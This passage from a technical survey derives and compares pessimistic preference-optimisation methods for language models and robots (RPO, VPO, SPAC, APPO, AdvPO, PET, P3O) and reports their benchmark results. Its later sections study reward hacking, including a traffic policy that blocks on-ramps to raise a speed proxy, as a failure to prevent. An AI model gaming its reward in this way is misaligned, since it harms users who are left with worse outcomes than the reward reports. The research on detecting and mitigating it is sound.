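The derivation involves two fixed policies, which may be the same. The KL penalty measures distance from the starting model, π₀, and the objective subtracts the reward of the reference policy, π_ref. With J_r(π) for the average reward that r gives to π's responses, the objective is

max over π of min over r of [J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref) − τ × KL(π, π₀) + β × loss(r)]

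loss(r) = average over the comparisons of −log σ(r(x,a⁺) − r(x,a⁻))

In each comparison, a⁺ is the response the person chose and a⁻ is the one they rejected. The consistency weight β does the same job as in ATAC. (Liu and colleagues put a weight η on the other terms instead, so β = 1/η.)

Solving this directly would mean searching for the worst reward function for every candidate language model. Four steps turn it into an ordinary training loss:

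1. **Exchange the maximum and the minimum.** This is valid if the class of reward functions is compact and the objective is convex in r, as it is for linear rewards with bounded weights.
2. **Find the best policy for a fixed r.** As the first section noted, this is π(a|x) = π₀(a|x)e^(r(x,a)/τ)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(a|x)e^(r(x,a)/τ) over all possible responses. Taking logarithms gives r(x,a) = τ log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) + τ log Z(x).
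3. **Insert this r into J_r(π) − τ × KL(π, π₀).** The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over π's own responses, so those logarithms cancel. The average of τ log Z(x) remains.
4. **Insert the same r into J_r(π_ref).** This gives the average of τ log(π/π₀) over the reference's responses, plus the average of τ log Z(x). Subtracting it cancels log Z(x).

It also cancels inside loss(r), as any constant for a prompt does. After dropping a term that depends only on π₀ and dividing by β, the problem is

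min over π of [DPO loss + (τ/β) × supervised loss]

DPO loss = average of −log σ(τ log(π(a⁺|x)/π₀(a⁺|x)) − τ log(π(a⁻|x)/π₀(a⁻|x)))

supervised loss = average of −log π(b|x) over responses b from π_ref

The cancellation makes the method practical, since no computer could calculate Z(x), a sum over every possible response. Liu and colleagues call the result regularized preference optimization (RPO). As in ATAC, a small β makes the model imitate the reference, and a very large β leaves only the fit to the data, which is plain DPO.

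The order of the maximum and minimum mattered for CQL because its worst-case critic could leave many policies tied for best. In RPO, the KL penalty leaves exactly one best policy for each reward function, so the policy that solves the problem with the maximum and minimum exchanged also solves the original. This equivalence also requires a convex class of reward functions. The reward functions that a neural network can represent do not generally form one, so the equivalence is an idealisation for real language models.

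### What remains without the reference

If we leave out J_r(π_ref), nothing cancels the average of τ log Z(x). By step 2, every reward function that leads to a given policy has the form τ log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) + c(x), with c(x) = τ log Z(x). The problem is then to minimise

average c(x) + β × DPO loss.

The remaining term is a constant that comparisons cannot determine, so the minimisation can lower it without limit for any policy. The choice of policy then depends only on the DPO loss, and the pessimism has no effect.

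Requiring rewards to be nonnegative would give the absolute objective some effect. The lowest permitted c(x) would then be τ times the logarithm of the largest factor by which π reduces any response's probability from its starting value. If the largest reduction is a thousandfold, the lowest permitted c(x) is about 6.9τ. But finding the largest reduction would again require searching over all possible responses.

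### A chosen response that loses probability

DPO training can make the chosen responses less likely, a known defect that the supervised loss corrects. The DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen response's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's, so the loss can fall even when both responses become less likely.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single prompt and three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is then log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^τ). To put numbers on the example, let τ = 1 and β = 10, so that the supervised loss has a weight of 0.1, and take the chosen response a as the reference's response:

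| Policy | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | DPO loss | Supervised loss | Combined loss | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.799 | 0.773 | 0.675 |
| P | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.033 | 1.204 | 0.153 | 0.305 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 0.925 |

P has the lowest DPO loss, even though the chosen response's probability has dropped from 0.45 to 0.30 and most of the probability has gone to c, which was not part of any comparison. Q has the lowest combined loss. The DPO loss is zero whenever π(b) = 0, no matter how the remaining probability is split between a and c, while the combined loss is lowest only when π(a) = 1.

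The supervised loss changes the direction of the DPO update by adding a push towards the reference's responses. Adjusting τ cannot replace this loss because, as Liu and colleagues point out, τ changes only the size of the update for each comparison.

### What RPO guarantees and how it performed

With n comparisons, τ = 1/√n and β of order √n, RPO's loss against any comparator π is, with high probability,

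J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ a constant × [(1 + e^R)² × (C(π)² + 1) × √d + KL(π, π₀)] / √n.

R is the largest possible reward, d measures the size of the reward class, and C(π) is the coverage coefficient of Zhan and colleagues. Like their bound, this one grows exponentially with R, but faster. C(π) is squared because the formula for β does not use it. If users knew C(π), they could set β in proportion to it, and the bound would contain C(π) instead of its square.

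The data must cover the reference as well as the comparator, so Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as the reference. These make up half of all recorded responses, so no response can be more than twice as frequent among them as in the full data. This choice also adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes the probabilities of the chosen responses.

They tested RPO on two language models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. In both, the chosen responses kept notably higher probabilities than under DPO. The benchmark scores improved less clearly:

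| Test | Starting model | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Mistral | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| MT-Bench, Gemma | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemma | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| GSM8K, Gemma | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval figures show how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer over one written by GPT-4, corrected for length. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. For that test, Liu and colleagues used a variant that divides the supervised loss by the length of the response.

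GPT-4 also compared RPO's answers with DPO's on 150 held-out prompts for each model. RPO won 56% of the comparisons for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model. With 150 prompts the standard error is about 4 points, so both results are within two standard errors of a tie. The evidence that the supervised loss keeps chosen responses probable is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves answers.

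### Setting a policy's average reward to zero

In the same month, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reached nearly the same loss without subtracting a reference's reward. Their method, VPO, considers only reward functions under which a fixed "calibration policy" has an average reward of zero. Among these, it picks the r that minimises

preference loss + α × [the highest value of J_r(π) − τ × KL(π, π₀) over all policies π].

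By step 3 above, the bracket equals the average of τ log Z(x). Since log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, we can work it out from the calibration policy's responses b:

τ log Z(x) = r(x,b) − τ log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x))

The average of r(x,b) is zero by assumption, which leaves −τ times the average of log(π/π₀) over the calibration policy's responses. This is the supervised loss again, apart from a constant. Cen and colleagues present VPO as a form of absolute pessimism, and their proof supports this. But the calibration policy also serves as a reference, as in the centring rules of the previous section.

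If the starting model is the calibration policy, the extra term is KL(π₀, π) plus a constant, with the two policies in the opposite order from the usual penalty. As a model's probability of writing the first section's one-in-a-million bad response approaches 1, the usual penalty approaches only about 13.8, whereas KL(π₀, π) grows without limit.

VPO also has a version for developers who can keep collecting comparisons. It reverses the sign of the extra term, so training pushes the model away from the calibration policy's responses and towards untested ones.

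The offline guarantee covers linear rewards, and its error bound shrinks as 1/√n, but it is weaker than Liu and colleagues' guarantee in one respect. The bound includes a term that measures how far the learned policy's average features are from the calibration policy's in directions the comparisons have rarely tested. Nobody knows the learned policy in advance, so this term is guaranteed to be small only if the comparisons vary in every direction.

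In simulated choices among ten actions, averaged over 50 runs, VPO came closer to the best policy than a learner that relied on the best-fitting reward. Cen and colleagues also trained three language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions. They report that VPO performed strongly against DPO and avoided overoptimization.

Both papers supplied a theory for something practitioners had already tried. Cen and colleagues cite two earlier methods. DPO-Positive added a term to stop the chosen responses from losing probability, and iterative reasoning preference optimization added a supervised loss to improve reasoning.

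### ATAC's game with a language model

Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, adapt ATAC more directly. Their method, SPAC, keeps the policy and the critic as opponents over several rounds. In round t, the critic is the reward function f that minimises

average f(x,a) over πₜ's responses − average f(x,b) over the reference's responses + β × loss(f).

The policy then multiplies the probability of each response by e^(f(x,a)/s) and rescales, where a larger s means a smaller step. Reversing this update gives the critic in terms of the two policies:

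f(x,a) = s log(πₜ₊₁(a|x)/πₜ(a|x)) + a constant for the prompt

In SPAC, the constant cancels again, so one network can serve as both the critic and the next policy. SPAC's training loss lowers the probability of the model's own latest responses, raises the probability of the reference's responses, and includes a DPO loss with πₜ as the starting model. RPO has no term for the model's own responses, so unlike SPAC it doesn't need to generate new text during training.

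At β = 0, SPAC becomes an imitation method called self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). A single round with a very large β is DPO.

In the theory, the starting model wrote the recorded responses and is also the reference. With n comparisons and T rounds, the loss against the optimal policy π* is at most

a constant × [(C × κ + R) × √(d/n) + R × √(KL(π*, π₁)/T)].

The coverage coefficient C measures how well the data cover π*, π₁ is the policy in the first round, and κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R). C is not squared, but only because Ji and colleagues set β in proportion to C√n, and users don't know C.

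The experiments depart from this theory. Ji and colleagues found that such a large β can make training unstable, so they used β = 1 and passed the critic's term through a log-sigmoid function. They ran only three rounds, too few for the 1/√T term to shrink much. The recorded responses came from models stronger than the starting model, and the reference term averaged over the chosen and rejected responses.

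They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons, using a third of it in each round:

| Model | Average over six benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.10 | 39.65 |
| DPO | 61.95 | 36.01 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 62.68 | 38.97 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 60.57 | 34.87 |
| SPAC, round 1 | 63.05 | 38.67 |
| SPAC, round 3 | 64.47 | 40.86 |

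SPAC kept improving on average, while SPIN, which ignores the rejected responses, lost most of its initial gain. DPO made the model worse at mathematics, and SPAC's final model was slightly better at it than the starting model. The comparison with DPO is not quite fair because DPO ran once, while SPAC restarted twice from its own latest model. Running DPO for three rounds would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition. But SPAC was already ahead after one round, with a third of the data. All these results come from one random seed.

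### ATAC's game with compared trajectories

In robotics, the transitions are unknown, so the cancellation that works for language models is not enough. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) starts from the objective of Zhan and colleagues, which requires an intractable search over sets of rewards and transitions. It replaces the sets with a game in which the reference is μ, the policy that collected the data.

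Their method, APPO, first fits a reward function r̂ to people's comparisons of trajectories. A critic f then implies a reward of its own at each step:

r_f(s,a) = f(s,a) − γ × average f(s′,π)

With two trajectories written h₀ and h₁, and r(h) for the total reward of h, the critic minimises

L_μ(π, f) + β × average of |[r_f(h₀) − r_f(h₁)] − [r̂(h₀) − r̂(h₁)]|.

L_μ is ATAC's measure of the policy's lead over μ, and computing it requires only the recorded states. The other term is a penalty that replaces ATAC's Bellman error. For a single trajectory, r_f(h) − r̂(h) is the sum of the critic's Bellman errors over its steps, so the penalty applies to the difference between two such sums. A critic that is wrong by the same total on every trajectory incurs no penalty. This is appropriate because comparisons can't reveal such an error. The penalty uses r̂ instead of people's answers, so it can also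 use pairs of trajectories that nobody has compared.

The guarantee bounds how much worse the learned policy can be than the optimal policy. Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons, the same as for Zhan and colleagues' method. It also takes up to 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories, compared with four times for theirs, a tradeoff for having an algorithm that computers can run. The theorem requires β to exceed the largest ratio of a trajectory's frequency under the optimal policy to its frequency in the data, which users rarely know.

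Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight tasks for a simulated robot arm, with 500 and 1,000 comparisons for each task. They chose datasets on which learners fail when the rewards are wrong, which rules out the survival instinct as an explanation for good scores. The main rival, called MR, trains a reward model in the same way and then applies IQL. The table shows success rates with 500 comparisons on four of the tasks:

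| Task | APPO | MR | IQL with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 81% | 61% | 75% |
| Press a button behind a wall | 64% | 0.3% | 56% |
| Pull a lever | 76% | 79% | 98% |
| Sweep | 27% | 87% | 98% |

APPO had the best average rank of the five preference-based methods, 2.1 against 2.3 for MR. Its success rate averaged 55% over all 16 combinations of task and dataset size, compared with 50% for MR, but each method did better than the other in eight of them. On two tasks APPO even beat IQL trained on the true rewards. This probably reflects a difference between the two learning algorithms, since 500 comparisons can't contain more information than the rewards themselves.

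Cheng and colleagues tested an absolute version of ATAC, but neither Kang and Oh nor Ji and colleagues did the same for their own methods. Their results therefore show that relative pessimism can compete with other methods, but not how much the reference term contributed.

### Replacing the supervised loss

Barla and colleagues (2026) object that RPO's guarantee relies on a reference policy that the data cover well. They argue that this condition often fails in practice because developers train small models on responses from larger commercial ones. UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from GPT-4.

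The objection is sound if the reference is the starting model, which may write quite differently from GPT-4. It is weaker against the version that Liu and colleagues tested, because the chosen responses are part of the data and the supervised loss needs only those responses, not the probabilities that GPT-4 gave them.

Barla and colleagues' own method, PEPO, has no supervised loss and relies instead on the minimum over several models described in the previous section. Each is the same language model with a different small add-on. They report consistent improvements over DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, although their proof covers only finite sets of prompts and responses.

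The supervised loss takes less compute because it needs only one model and adds no computation when the model answers a prompt. PEPO draws a response from one of its models, accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, and repeats until it accepts one. The more the models disagree about a prompt, the more draws this takes.

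## Is a preference-trained policy guaranteed to be no worse than its reference?

A preference-trained policy is guaranteed to be no worse than its reference if training solves the relative objective exactly, the uncertainty set contains the true reward, and the KL penalty is measured from that reference. The policy's true average reward then exceeds the reference's by at least τ times the KL divergence between them. Real training meets these conditions only approximately, which weakens the guarantee by amounts we can partly calculate.

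### The guarantee for an exact solution

Give each policy the score

S(π) = min over r of [J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref)] − τ × KL(π, π_ref),

where r ranges over the uncertainty set. The reference scores 0, because both terms vanish. The learned policy π̂ has the highest score, so S(π̂) is at least 0. Since the true reward is in the set, the true lead is at least as large as the worst-case lead. Writing J for true average reward,

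J(π̂) − J(π_ref) ≥ min over r of [J_r(π̂) − J_r(π_ref)] ≥ τ × KL(π̂, π_ref).

With τ = 0.05 and a divergence of 10, the policy is at least 0.5 better than the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that is 0.5 better wins about 62% of comparisons. The learner moves away from the reference only if the worst-case lead is at least as large as the penalty, so moving away does not itself cause the improvement.

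If the learner can choose any policy, the lead is at least τ × [KL(π̂, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, π̂)]. This is because π̂ is then the best policy for some reward function r̂ that is either in the set or an average of functions in it. As the previous section showed, r̂ equals τ log(π̂/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Averaging r̂ over each policy's responses and subtracting π_ref's average from π̂'s gives τ times the sum of the two divergences.

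For example, suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability, the data show that the first is at least 0.22 better, and τ = 0.1. The learned policy picks the first response 90% of the time, so its true expected reward exceeds the reference's by at least 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.088. The divergences are 0.368 and 0.511. Multiplying the first by τ gives the simpler bound, 0.037, and multiplying their sum by τ gives the stronger one, 0.088.

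Ordinary RLHF satisfies the same inequality, but only for the fitted reward model, which can be wrong about the responses that training favours. With absolute pessimism and the same penalty, the argument gives

J(π̂) ≥ min over r of J_r(π_ref) + τ × KL(π̂, π_ref).

This compares the learned policy with the reference's worst-case value, which may be far below its true value.

### What the penalised form gives up

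RPO and similar methods don't use a fixed uncertainty set. They add β × loss(r) to the score and minimise over a whole class of reward functions. The reference's score is then β times the lowest loss in the class, and the learned policy's score must be at least as high. Inserting the true reward r* into the learned policy's score gives

J(π̂) − J(π_ref) ≥ τ × KL(π̂, π_ref) − β × [loss(r*) − lowest loss].

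The bracketed term is the true reward's excess preference loss. It is usually positive because some other reward function fits the random variation in people's choices slightly better.

The likelihood argument from the ARMOR section shows that the excess is at most log(K/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, for K reward functions and n comparisons. With a million reward functions, δ = 5% and 60,000 comparisons, the excess is at most 0.00028. If β is √n, or about 245, the guarantee drops by at most 0.07. If β is 6,000, it could drop by 1.7, which is more than most policies could gain. Trusting the data too much therefore weakens the guarantee, as it did for ATAC, where β had to grow more slowly than n.

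This bound requires no assumption about coverage. Coverage determines how much the policy can gain over the reference, as in the theorems for RPO.

### A baseline that differs from the anchor

In RPO's experiments, the baseline was the chosen responses, but the KL penalty measured distance from the starting model π₀. Write π_c for a policy that produces responses as good as the chosen ones because it has the same distribution. Its lead over the baseline is zero under every reward function, so its score is −τ × KL(π_c, π₀), apart from the loss term. If π_c is among the candidates, the same argument gives

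J(π̂) ≥ J(π_c) − τ × KL(π_c, π₀) + τ × KL(π̂, π₀) − β × [loss(r*) − lowest loss].

If we drop the positive KL term, the policy's value is guaranteed to be at least that of the chosen responses, minus τ times those responses' divergence from the starting model and minus the same allowance for β.

The penalty is small if the starting model wrote both responses in each pair. Choosing between two of its responses can at most double the probability of any response, so the divergence is at most log 2, or about 0.69. With τ = 0.05, the penalty is at most 0.035.

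Suppose the starting model gives equal probability to two responses whose true rewards differ by 1. Half of the pairs contain both responses, and people choose the better one in 73% of these. The better response therefore makes up 61.6% of the chosen responses, so their average reward is 0.116 higher than the starting model's. The distribution of chosen responses has a divergence of 0.027 from the starting model. With τ = 0.05, the learned policy's average reward is therefore guaranteed to be at least about 0.114 higher than the starting model's, before the allowance for β.

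The calculation treats the recorded responses as samples from π_c, which adds sampling error to the estimate of the baseline's reward. A policy that reproduced the recorded text exactly would diverge far more from the starting model. If the starting model gives a 200-token response an average log-probability of −1 per token, the divergence is 200, and the penalty at τ = 0.05 is 10 units of reward, which would make the guarantee worthless.

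### Which reference to use

| Reference | Guaranteed value, before the allowance for β |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Its own value + τ × KL(π̂, π₀) |
| Chosen responses | Their value − τ × KL(π_c, π₀) |
| Stronger demonstrations | Their value − τ × KL(demonstrations, π₀) |

The starting model is the safest choice of reference. It is certainly among the candidate policies, and developers can sample from it freely and compute its probabilities. But a guarantee of doing no worse than the starting model is modest, and if other models wrote the compared responses, the data may provide little information about how much a new policy would improve on it. Barla and colleagues consider this situation common.

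Chosen responses are a better baseline when raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Using them requires no extra data, and the existing data covers them well. But if a much larger model wrote them, the policy being trained may be unable to reproduce them, so no candidate policy is certain to match the baseline.

Expert demonstrations have the highest value but often diverge most from the starting model, and the people who compared responses may never have seen anything like them. A very good reference also leaves little room for improvement. If it is a fixed point, the learner can do no better than imitate it, regardless of the comparison data.

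Developers can avoid the divergence term by first training the starting model to imitate the demonstrations, then using the result as both baseline and anchor. The guarantee is then relative to this imitation model, which may be worse than the demonstrations.

### What breaks the guarantee

If the reward class omits the true reward, the first inequality in the proof is not guaranteed to hold. If the closest reward function in the set misestimates the difference in value between π̂ and the reference by at most ε, the guaranteed improvement falls by ε. A good fit to the comparisons does not ensure a small ε, because π̂ may generate responses unlike the ones people compared.

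Biased raters cause a failure that more data cannot fix. If people treat a long answer as 0.5 better than an equally good short one, their comparisons reflect the true reward plus this bonus. A policy that raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80% gains 0.3 from the bonus alone, so its true reward can fall by up to 0.3 without its apparent reward falling. The true reward's excess loss no longer shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, so with β proportional to √n, the amount subtracted in the penalised bound grows with the dataset.

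A weak inner adversary lowers the guarantee more directly. If training overestimates π̂'s worst-case score by ε, the guarantee drops by ε. It also drops by however much the policy itself falls short of the highest score. These errors are hard to measure in a language model, because finding the worst reward function exactly is as hard as the original problem.

### A test with and without reference responses

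*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about the reference term. Its method, AdvPO, is relative. It subtracts the average reward of reference responses and searches for the worst reward within a region around the fitted model.

A reward model turns a response into a list of features and multiplies these by final-layer weights. AdvPO holds the features fixed and varies only the weights, so the worst case has a formula like Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's. They compute the region of allowed weights from the differences in features within pairs, but AdvPO computes it from the features of individual responses. AdvPO's region therefore also limits the overall level of reward, which comparisons don't measure. This probably keeps penalties from becoming enormous in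 the version without reference responses.

The derivation above does not require the reference responses to have a positive true average reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that the policy will outperform the reference responses if that average is positive, but its sign is meaningless because the zero point of rewards is arbitrary.

They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on Anthropic HH (conversations with an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). GPT-4 judged each pair of answers once in each order. When it judged the pair a tie or its two verdicts differed, three people voted. The table shows the percentage of AdvPO's answers that won, tied and lost, on 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard algorithm for training a language model on a reward.

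| AdvPO against | HH: win / tie / loss | TL;DR: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Separate penalty for each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |

Reference responses made a large difference on TL;DR, but on HH the result of 73 wins against 61 losses is only about one standard error from a tie. Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the quality of the references, which was high on TL;DR and uneven on HH.

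Pessimism may not explain all of AdvPO's gain on TL;DR. Subtracting a fixed response's reward does not change PPO's best policy, since PPO uses a single reward model. Yet PPO came much closer to AdvPO on TL;DR when it used reference responses, so these responses probably also made training easier. AdvPO's final model was also selected partly by whether its uncertainty had stabilised, a check that was not applied to PPO.

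A separate test omitted the KL penalty and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. Under PPO, the scores given by this larger model eventually fell while the training reward kept rising. AdvPO avoided this decline.

### Training without a KL penalty

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether relative pessimism can replace the KL penalty altogether, using a method called pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET). PET is relative because it trains a reward model to fit the comparisons while minimizing the current policy's reward advantage over a fixed reference. During this stage, the policy uses best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses to each prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest. PPO then trains a new policy using the finished reward model.

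One experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summarization dataset. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared the model's summaries with human-written ones and picked the starting model's summary 25.6% of the time.

| Reward model | KL penalty in PPO? | Wins against human summaries | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
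| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model produced a policy much worse than the reference, while training against the pessimistic one produced a much better policy. The better policy also diverged far from the reference, so a large divergence need not mean low quality. But PET's best result was only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, so it made the penalty unnecessary without clearly improving the summaries.

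The theorem of Xu and colleagues covers only part of the experiment. It bounds how far the best-of-n policy falls short of any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. In the last stage, PPO searches a wider range of policies, including some that the reward model was not trained against. PPO also optimises a fixed reward function rather than an adversarial one that changes in response to the policy. The study did not test the method without the reference term, so the results do not show how much that term contributed.

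*From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper, proves that pessimistic best-of-n sampling can beat the ordinary version in a simplified model. The paper notes that this setup does not realistically describe language or reward modelling.

### An opponent instead of a fixed reference

People's preferences can form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a, which no reward function can represent. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a preference function p(a,b), the probability that a person prefers a to b.

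Comparing against a fixed reference would give a guarantee here too. Any policy beats itself with probability 1/2 under every preference function, just as its lead over itself is zero under every reward. The policy with the highest worst-case probability of beating the reference therefore beats it with probability at least 1/2, even in the worst case.

Gupta and colleagues seek a stronger guarantee. Their pessimism is relative to an opponent that changes during training, and the learner tries not to lose to whichever policy is hardest to beat. This can backfire if the opponent is allowed to use untested responses. Suppose people always prefer a to b, and nobody has compared either with c. A learner that always picks a might always lose to c, so the pessimistic solution picks c half the time.

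Their remedy is to restrict the opponent to policies that the data cover. The learned policy then beats any covered policy with probability at least

1/2 − 2√(C × ε).

C is a coverage coefficient, and ε bounds how much the plausible preference functions disagree, on average, about pairs from the data. If C is 4 and ε is 0.0004, the probability is at least 42%. For the policy that collected the data, C can be 1, which raises the lower bound to 46%.

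This guarantee does not extend to P3O, the practical algorithm. P3O replaces the restriction with a KL penalty and maximises an upper bound on the objective, whereas a safe score would be a lower bound. A variant called PRPO uses reward functions instead of general preferences.

Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the trained models' answers. On summarisation with a 770-million-parameter model, P3O beat DPO 65% of the time and REINFORCE, a standard reward-based method, 63% of the time. On a helpfulness task with an 8-billion-parameter model, P3O beat DPO 69% of the time and REINFORCE 54% of the time, but it lost 67% of the time to Nash-EMA, which also uses a preference model but no pessimism.

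Nash-EMA's and REINFORCE's helpfulness answers were 40–50% longer than P3O's and PRPO's, and Gupta and colleagues attribute Nash-EMA's win to the judge's preference for longer answers. P3O did much better when they asked the judge to value concision as well, which supports their explanation but also shows how much the result depends on the judging criteria.

### Penalties on individual responses

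*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* trains a reward model to discard features that do not help predict preferences. It then penalises responses whose remaining features are far from those of the starting model's responses, using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average relative to the spread in each direction. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers.

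The paper shows that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective. This pessimism is relative because the distance is measured from the starting model's average, which serves as the reference vector. But the method penalizes each response separately, and the starting model's own responses vary around their average, so the starting model does not score zero. With k features, the average distance of these responses is at most √k, so the learned policy could be worse than the starting model by up to √k times the penalty weight, even if the uncertainty set contains the true reward.

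Hahami and colleagues also penalise individual responses, but their pessimism is absolute. They start with a probability distribution over a response's reward and let an adversary make it worse, at a cost of τ times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original. The worst case is

−τ × log(average of e^(−r/τ)).

For a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², this equals m − σ²/(2τ). The paper recommends this as the default. When σ = 0.5, the penalty σ²/(2τ) is 0.25 at τ = 0.5 and 2.5 at τ = 0.05. Lowering τ to loosen the tie to the reference model therefore also increases pessimism about rewards. Hahami and colleagues use the same τ for both purposes only for simplicity and note that the two coefficients can differ.

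The absolute form can penalise the wrong response. Suppose two reward models score three responses, and τ = 1:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean minus σ²/2 | Mean lead over the reference minus its σ²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Response a beats the reference by 1 under both models, while b beats it by 3 under one model and loses to it by 1 under the other. The absolute penalty still ranks b above a, because b's score is the same under both models. Computing the variance after subtracting the reference's score fixes this and ranks a above b.

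### Reward hacking as doing worse than a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. The training reward, called a proxy, must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the reference is the base policy, a policy that is no worse than its reference therefore avoids reward hacking by definition.

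In one traffic simulation, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the true goal is short commutes. The two agree under ordinary driving, but a policy trained on speed alone learns to block the on-ramps. Cars on the highway then go faster, while cars on the ramps never move.

To see how much a policy can safely change, we standardise both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. We write ρ for their correlation, and p(π) and t(π) for the average standardised proxy and true rewards under π. The χ² divergence of π from the base policy is the average of (frequency ratio − 1)² over the base policy's behaviour, where the frequency ratio is how often π produces a behaviour divided by how often the base policy does.

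The proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average under π is at most √χ². Rearranging gives their theorem, for any policy that avoids behaviour the base policy never shows:

t(π) ≥ [p(π) − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)] / ρ.

With ρ = 0.8, p(π) = 1 and χ² = 1.5, the true reward improves by at least 0.33 standard deviations.

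In an RLHF experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The median true reward over five runs was 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 after training on the proxy alone. It was 16.81 with the usual KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty, but this difference of 0.13 is small compared with the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

The choice of penalty mattered more in longer tasks. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses at each step can eventually lead to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in how often each state-action pair occurred improved on the base policy, but penalising changes in the actions did not. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty weights using the true reward, which developers normally cannot observe.

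Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the definition into a worst-case objective. Their uncertainty set contains every reward with correlation ρ to the proxy. They fix the base policy's average reward at the same number throughout the set, so absolute and relative pessimism coincide. The worst case is

ρ × p(π) − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − p(π)²).

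In the example above, this gives 0.38 instead of 0.33. Algebra shows that both bounds are positive for the same policies, those for which p(π) exceeds √((1 − ρ²)χ²). The newer bound therefore guarantees larger gains but does not show that any more policies are improvements.

The base policy scores zero, so the highest-scoring policy cannot be worse than it if the assumed correlation is right. If the real correlation in the example were 0.5, the same policy could be 0.11 standard deviations worse than the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng report that their method achieves better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across five simulated environments. This is expected because their method optimises worst-case return directly, but they also report higher average returns over a wide range of correlations.

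Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect new comparisons instead of assuming a correlation. They train a policy on a hand-written proxy reward, ask people to compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, and use the answers to learn a correction to the proxy. They then repeat the process with the corrected reward.

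When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the preferred one. On a set of reward-hacking tasks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But it requires people to judge each new policy's behaviour, which is impossible when learning from only a fixed dataset.
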